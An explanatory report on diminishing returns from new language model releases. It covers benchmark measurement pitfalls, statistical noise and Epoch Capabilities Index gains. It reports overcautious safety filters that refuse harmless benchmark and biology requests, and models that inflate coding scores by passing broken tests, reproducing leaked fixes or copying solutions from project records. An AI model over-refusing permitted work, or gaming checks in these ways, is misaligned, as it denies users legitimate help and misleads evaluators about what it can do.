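# Diminishing returns from new large language models: how much each release adds, and for which work

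## The claim that new models add little, and what it could mean

A large language model is a program that writes text or code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that sell them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now release new ones every few weeks or months. The pace used to be slower. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

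Some people who use or pay for these models doubt that the new ones are worth much. The strongest version of their argument is that companies can still raise scores on the tests they train for, but the broad ability that made GPT-4 startling has nearly stopped growing. On this view, a lawyer, teacher or analyst could skip several releases and hardly notice, and gains remain large only in a few technical fields where a computer can check the answer, above all computer security. The part about general ability dates from the summer of 2025, and the part about security from 2026. Even programmers were losing enthusiasm for the top models in 2026, judging by the headline of The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*.

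### GPT-5 and the summer of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised high expectations. At the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the reaction in *GPT-5*. Users posted examples of the model's elementary errors within hours. On the prediction market Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance" and barely better than Grok 4, a rival model released the month before.

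Some of the criticism was about the product rather than the model. OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-5, along with a router, software that chose a model for each question. It removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice, and the router failed at launch, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports. OpenAI then gave paying users their old models back. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor cited by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), observed that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. GPT-5 topped one independent ranking at its highest setting but ranked below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found that the model narrowly led or nearly tied with its rivals, and that its improvement on a test of advanced mathematics was in line with the existing trend.

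Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, proposed a theory to explain the disappointment in an essay for *The New Yorker* that month. *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* summarises the essay for his own readers. His argument depends on how companies make a model.

Companies begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model a vast body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Companies then refine it in post-training, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes similar output more likely. Since late 2024, companies have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out their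 working at length before they answer. Such a model can do better on a hard question by writing more, so part of its performance now comes from the computing power used while it answers.

Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because they were pretrained at a larger scale, that further scaling after GPT-4 brought smaller gains, and that companies therefore turned to post-training. As he put it, "Pre-training can be said to produce the vehicle; post-training soups it up." He suspected that the improvements since then had been real but narrow. This is plausible because reinforcement learning needs a score, and scores are easiest to produce where a machine can check the result, as when a program has to pass tests. Newport also quoted Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies describe 2025 models as much more useful to them than 2024 models.

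The turn to post-training did happen. Each whole-number GPT up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the training compute (the total amount of calculation) of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, a very large model from earlier that year. GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

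The claim that pretraining had stopped working is much more doubtful. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored on that trend or slightly above it. Pretraining was still improving scores as much as before, but post-training had become a better use of money. Epoch AI gives an example in round figures. A company that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could, with the new techniques, reach the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. So a company might well put off larger pretraining runs for a while without having hit any limit.

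The other line of reply concerned the critics' comparisons. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* pointed out that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap from much older technology. Some also relied on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on which earlier models already scored highly. On MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so GPT-5 had no room for a comparable jump. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that still had room for large gains, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

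The prediction that models would plateau has proved wrong. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified in independent testing, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of models. In November the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Rising scores on programming problems cannot refute Marcus's remark about usefulness, though, because he was talking about customers.

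### What counts as a release

Version numbers are no longer even a rough guide to how much a new model improves on the last, and a company now sells several models at once under one number. OpenAI currently has GPT-6.2 Astra, which it recommends for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it recommends for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic offers its top model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The underlying model is the same, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus models are a tier below. Google's current family is Gemini 4, with named versions such as Gemini 4 Neon.

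Developers pay by the token, at one rate for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, set the November prices side by side:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

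A job in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $6 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.50 on GPT-6.2 Sol, before any discounts. Jobs of that size are common for agents. An agent is a model running inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can open files, run programs, look at the result and try again.

The bill also depends on the effort setting, which lets a user choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost about 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum.

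A sentence such as "the new model is hardly better" can therefore mean several things. The natural comparison is between a release and its predecessor, the model it replaces in the same company's line and, where possible, the same price tier. For GPT-6.2 Sol, that is GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone who moves from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol changes both tier and version, and may find the newer model worse at some things but still a bargain.

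### Four meanings of diminishing returns

In economics, returns diminish when each additional unit of an input yields less than the one before. People who say this about language models may be referring to any of at least four inputs: training compute, time, releases, or the user's own money or effort.

Returns per unit of training compute have diminished all along. On the usual trends, each equal step in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the tenth billion dollars buys less improvement than the first. This was true of both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although only GPT-4 astonished people. Progress continued because companies multiplied their spending and found better methods, so a user can infer very little about next year's model from falling returns to compute.

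The gain per release can shrink while the gain per year grows if releases come closer together, as happened with GPT-5. METR measures models by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 multiplied GPT-3's time horizon by 36, and that GPT-5 multiplied GPT-4's by 25. But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the first gain was about 3.5-fold a year and the second about 3.8-fold. Hardly anyone experienced the second gain all at once, because OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 in between. For a customer who had used each of those models, GPT-5 was another small improvement.

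The combined index moved in a similar way. Epoch AI finds that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration came in April 2024, just when the top-scoring model began to change often. Yearly progress can speed up while each release adds less, so people who complain about the releases and people impressed by the year's progress can both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top score used to rise 12 points a year in a single release and now rises 24 points a year over seven releases. The yearly gain has doubled, but each release adds, on average, less than a third of what it did before.

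Returns per user or per dollar depend on what the user needs done. If last year's model already drafted a landlord's letters without mistakes, a better one cannot improve them. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark on this assumption in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that "many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2," so they test only fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect frontier models to matter most.

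Users can also gain from a new model that does not advance the frontier of AI capability. OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship of eleven weeks earlier. Kaliaperumal counts 23 benchmarks on which OpenAI reported results for both models. Luna scored lower on 14 of them, including a test of recalling details from very long documents, where it scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82%. But it scored higher on seven of the ten that dealt with agentic and professional work, so it was a large improvement for a firm with that sort of work and no very long documents. Some releases both advance the frontier and lower the cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI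 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

Returns to compute matter mostly to the companies that pay for training and to their investors. The following chapters cover returns per year, per release, and per user or dollar.

### Why security became the exception

"Narrow security uses" here means finding, exploiting, and fixing flaws in software. By July 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. It was not obvious beforehand that new models would do especially well at this work, and in 2025 a security start-up had complained that newer models barely helped its product. But the work suits reinforcement learning, because an attack on a test system either gets in or does not.

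The idea probably took hold in public because of the way Anthropic sold its models. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Anson Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gathered the public evidence on whether the alarm was justified. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone but passed certain requests about security, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure operators. Anthropic had set the filters cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, and it said they affected under 5% of sessions.

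Under this arrangement, customers heard most about security, the ability they could least try. This is weak evidence that other abilities had stalled. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic also announced gains in office work, software engineering and scientific research at the same launch. Those gains came with the version that anyone could buy.

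## How a difference between two models is measured and what distorts it

The gains companies announce at launch are mostly differences between benchmark scores. To produce one, an evaluator (the company or an outside group) picks two models and a set of tasks and runs both models in a harness. The evaluator also decides how long the models may reason, how much they may spend, and how to turn the results into a score. Any of these choices can widen or narrow the gap while the models stay the same.

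### The pair and the tasks

The choice of the older model can affect the measured difference more than anything else. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 90% on Vibe Code Bench, a coding benchmark, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). That was about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which had taken first place in Vals AI's overall ranking a week earlier. Six months before Fable 5's result, no model had reached 20% on the benchmark. The gain is therefore about 8 points when measured over a single release and more than 70 points when measured over half a year of releases.

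Price tiers cause a similar confusion. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench, a coding test from the maker of the Cursor editor, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 a task, while the older Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. The scores alone show no progress from Fable 5 to Opus 5, but Opus 5 costs less than half as much per task, and its predecessor in the Opus line was Opus 4.8.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to show. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one release. A reader cannot follow most of these scores from company to company, and often not even from one release to the next. (The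 count leaves out the longer technical documents, where some of the missing scores may appear.)

The usual remedy is for an outside group to run the same tests on every model. These checks have mostly confirmed the scores that companies do publish. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, on models from 2023 to 2025, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. Selective reporting is therefore probably a bigger problem than false reporting.

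### The harness, the effort setting and the budget

When a model works as an agent, its score depends partly on the harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. If a company tests its new model in this year's harness and compares the result with an older model's score from last year's harness, the difference includes a year of improvements to the harness.

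In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The higher score depended on an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Every frontier model tested at the benchmark's launch had scored below 1%, so the gain is very large either way, but only the 62.7% score leaves much room to measure further improvement.

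A uniform harness makes models easier to compare, which is why the Center for AI Safety uses a single plain command-line harness for all models in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A company's own harness gives a better idea of what its customers can get. An evaluator who can afford it should run both.

The computing resources available during a test also affect scores. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, some tasks crashed after a brief spike in memory use. Generous limits also let the model try approaches that need a large machine, such as installing heavy software libraries. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than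 3 points unless the evaluator has documented and matched the set-up. The developers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to choose limits that no longer affect the scores.

A company can exaggerate a new model's improvement by running it at maximum effort and its predecessor at the default. GPT-5's place in one ranking, as noted earlier, depended heavily on the effort setting. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, staff take the best score a model reached at any setting, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. This rule is consistent, but it measures the most a model can do, and a customer on the default setting may get less. Settings can also fail unnoticed. Epoch AI found that a fault between two service providers kept the effort setting from reaching one of OpenAI's open models, which then performed the same at all three levels. Providers also made more errors running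 a newer open model than an established one, so a new model can look worse in its first weeks than it is.

A tight inference budget can likewise hide a gain, if the newer model makes better use of extra tokens than the older one.

### Refusals and the scoring rule

An evaluator also has to decide how to score a task that the model declines, a choice that mattered greatly for Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the safety filters described earlier passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface that most evaluators use, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either retry it on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with retries and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. These scores ranked it 2nd and 94th, respectively. Neither score is a clean measure of the underlying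 model, because Opus 4.8 earned part of the first and the filters caused most of the drop in the second.

A filter can cancel much of the gain from a release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back under the same name with an additional cybersecurity filter. Its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3%, so the filter cut Fable's lead over it roughly in half. Nearly all of the drop came from debugging with system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 70% to 50%. Performance on office tasks did not measurably change, with 243 of 480 solved, compared with 246 before.

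Refusals also depend on the harness. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49% of the time in the Pi harness and 17% in Anthropic's Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code usually led to more refusals than Pi, so the choice of harness could favour either model.

Some evaluators now publish both scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from the fallback models and 79% without it. Companies can also switch the filters off for their own tests. OpenAI did this on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but customers use a version with the filters on.

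### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose an older model solves 400 of 500 questions, or 80%, and its successor solves 410, or 82%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures this variation. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.8 points for the older model and 1.7 for the newer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes two ways to compare such scores. The unpaired method treats them as results from separate tests and combines their standard errors into one of about 2.5 points (√(1.8² + 1.7²)). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the difference, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

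The paired method uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose the results were these:

| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Newer model right** | 385 | 25 |
| **Newer model wrong** | 15 | 75 |

The models did equally well on 460 questions, so the evidence for a difference comes from the other 40. If the newer model alone solves *b* questions and the older alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Here it is √39.8/500, or about 1.3 points, half the unpaired figure. The interval now runs from −0.5 to +4.5 points, which still includes zero, so the 2-point gain is not conclusive with either method. With the same proportions, the gain would reach the usual 95% threshold at about 770 questions with pairing and about 2,950 without.

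Real comparisons are usually noisier than this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which here would be 1.8 points. With that standard error, a gap on a 500-question benchmark would have to reach about 3.5 points to stand out from the noise. Some of the noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and an evaluator can reduce it by averaging several attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% need to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, by 8 with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

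Many evaluators run each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be only noise. Published error bars can also be too narrow. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

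Selective reporting can make chance differences look like progress. Suppose a company compares a new model with an equally good older one on 20 unrelated benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has a standard error of 2 points. If the company announces only the new model's five best results, they will show a gain of about 2.4 points on average.

The same uncertainty applies to claims that a release added nothing. In the paired example, the result fits a true gain of 4 points as well as a gain of zero. If five releases in a row each add 2 points, each step may be inconclusive by itself, but the total rise from 80% to 90% is far larger than chance would plausibly produce, even without pairing.

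### Scores near the ceiling

If one model completes 80% of the tasks in a test and the next completes 90%, failures fall by half, from 20 in every 100 tasks to 10. A rise from 90% to 95% also halves failures, from 10 to 5, but adds only half as many points to the score. A steady rate of improvement can therefore look like a slowdown on a chart of scores.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort the measured difference between models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, so failures fell from 13.6% to 9.8%, a cut of a little over a quarter. But if both models lost all the faulty questions, their failures on the sound ones fell from 7.1% to 3.3% of the test,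 a cut of more than half. A score above the 93% ceiling could mean that a model has learned the mistakes in the key.

When Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. The correction was large for FrontierMath, its benchmark of research-level mathematics, because 40% of the problems in the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part, had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* found that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. Dividing that by the 60% of problems that were sound gives about 21% of the highest attainable score. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that corrected or removed the faulty problems.

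Faulty benchmark tasks usually change models' scores more than their ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, no correction will help, and evaluators need harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch, according to OpenAI. That same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a much harder test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still unsolved as of August 2026. A model has at most $300 to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

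GPT-6 Astra solved two open problems and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, which would be too few problems for the statistics above. But a model is unlikely to solve an open problem by luck, and on repeated attempts Astra solved one of the two six times out of six and the other four out of four. The two scores of zero are harder to interpret, because Sol may well be better at mathematics than GPT-5.5, but a test too hard for both would not show it. Benchmarks are poor at separating models when their scores are all near zero or all near the maximum.

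### Leaked answers and tuned models

A model can also do well because its training data contained the answers. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which many companies use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such leaks, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes, sometimes word for word. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number. The gain between two models looks too large if only the newer one has seen the answers, and may look too small if both have.

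The last 15 points or so on this benchmark are weak evidence of better programming. Engineers at OpenAI reviewed 138 problems, out of 500, that an earlier model had often failed, and judged about 82 of them (59%) so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, so it must have passed most of them, either by guessing what the hidden tests required or because it had seen the fixes.

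OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

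Evaluators can avoid leaks by keeping the questions private or by using new ones. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, using software flaws from the previous three months. The Erdős problems had no known solutions when the benchmark began, so none could have leaked. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

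Tuning a model to a benchmark is harder to detect than a leak, because the developer needs no access to the questions. On LM Arena, people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In 2025 Meta advertised second place there for Llama 4 Maverick. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) recounts that the score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, while developers received a different version. The obvious remedy is to test only the version that customers can get. When a developer has access to some of the questions, evaluators can withhold the rest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, but Epoch AI withheld the other 20 so it could check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the problems the company had seen.

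### What harder tests cost

Good new tests are expensive and quickly become too easy for new models. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, staff discuss benchmarks that cost millions of dollars and last a year or two at best, while most saturate within months. Tom Adamczewski, one of the staff members, built MirrorCode, a programming benchmark in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. His colleague Greg Burnham is less worried. He points out that GPQA lasted about two years because its makers paid for many experts to review each question, and that even a test that models solve on the day of its release replaces a vague impression with a number.

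Unsolved problems don't require anyone to write an answer key, but testing models on them is expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra once on each of the 68 Erdős problems cost Epoch AI roughly $20,000.

Time horizons are expensive to measure because METR has to pay people to do the tasks to learn how long each one takes. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take the time off from their jobs. As of April 2026, METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been tenfold or close to nothing.

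## How much each release has added on a combined scale since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best available record of what each release has added because it places models and benchmarks on one scale. Researchers can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks and to measure two years of progress, even when individual benchmarks saturate within months.

### How the index works

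Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every model gets one number, its capability *C*. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they predict the model's score on the benchmark:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases past that point. It is steeper when the questions are about equally hard than when the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

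An invented example shows how this joins benchmarks that few models share. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one each have a slope of 0.1 per point. Model A was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its capability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, which puts its capability 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark must therefore be 30 points harder than the easy one. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

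Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that bring all the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks to ensure enough overlap.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, those two scores carry no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model scoring 150 is not 15% more capable than one scoring 130, just as 23°C is not 15%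 hotter than 20°C.

A single number per model is a crude summary, but it accounted for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a paper on how fast AI models lose their market value, provides an outside check because it uses a capability measure built from other benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, it finds a correlation of 0.95 between that measure and the ECI.

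The prediction errors follow a pattern by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field, so a release that improved only at computer security could score almost the same as its predecessor.

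Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. In Epoch AI's earlier table, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, two points behind Gemini 3 Pro. In the September 2026 data, it scores 153.3, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Differences of a point or two between models are about as large as these revisions.

### Fourteen points a year

The top score on the index has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. The faster rate is based on 13 models that each set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) in June 2026. The slower rate is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

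The non-reasoning models that set records came out about 80 days apart, and each beat the previous one by an average of 1.3 points. The reasoning models that set records came out about 53 days apart and gained an average of 2.2 points, or 1.8 without the first gain, which was 6 points from o1-mini to o1. Records therefore came more often and rose by more on average, which is evidence against the claim that each new model adds less.

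Epoch AI's earlier table, which reached back further, gave GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6 and GPT-4 a score of 125.8, a gain of about 7 points in one release, though the interval on each score is about 18 points wide. The largest gain by any later record-setting model was 6.6 points, by o1-mini, which few people outside the field noticed. Someone who compares each release's gain with GPT-4's therefore has some grounds for disappointment, even though later releases have together added much more.

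The record score rises unevenly over periods of a few months. No model beat Fable 5 between 9 June 2026 and 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data. By the end of August the trend line had reached 165, but the record was still 162.5, close to the bottom of the range in which Epoch AI expected the next leader to score. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and scored 166, so it would have been wrong to conclude in August that scores had plateaued.

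If a company keeps to the trend of 14 points a year and releases a model every two months, each model adds about 2.3 points. Monthly releases would add 1.2 points each, and yearly releases would add 14. On the invented benchmarks above, a gain of 2.3 points would raise a score from 50% to about 56%, and a gain of 14 would raise it to 80%. A model already at 95% would gain only one percentage point from the same 2.3 points.

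GPT-4 led the index for a year, so people had time to get used to it and its faults before anything better arrived. That probably shaped what they expect. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

### Two model lines, release by release

The models that set records come from several companies, but most customers follow one company's releases, so the table shows Anthropic's Opus line and OpenAI's main GPT-5 line in Epoch AI's September data. The last column gives the gain each release would have made if scores had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the previous release.

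| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Step at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 149.97 | 148.0–152.7 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 154.98 | 153.3–156.6 | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.93 | 154.1–157.7 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 155.6–159.8 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.59 | 158.9–164.7 | +3.9 | +2.2 |
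| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.31 | 151.7–155.1 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.49 | 154.6–158.4 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.67 | 156.4–161.5 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.06 | 158.7–164.4 | +2.4 | +3.0 |

Opus 4.7 scored about one point higher than Opus 4.6, and a customer who upgraded in April could fairly have called the release a disappointment. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, with three models in between, the score rose 11.6 points in eight months. That is about half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took OpenAI 29 months. OpenAI's models improved more steadily, gaining 7.8 points in seven months, almost exactly in line with the trend.

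GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5's 150, so it added nothing measurable. OpenAI's rate of improvement therefore depends on the starting point, and counted from GPT-5 in August 2025 it was 12 points a year instead of 13.5. Google's cheaper Flash models improved more slowly, from 151.7 in December 2025 to 157.1 in August 2026, or about 8 points a year. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so, as with GPT-5.1, the new version number didn't guarantee a better model.

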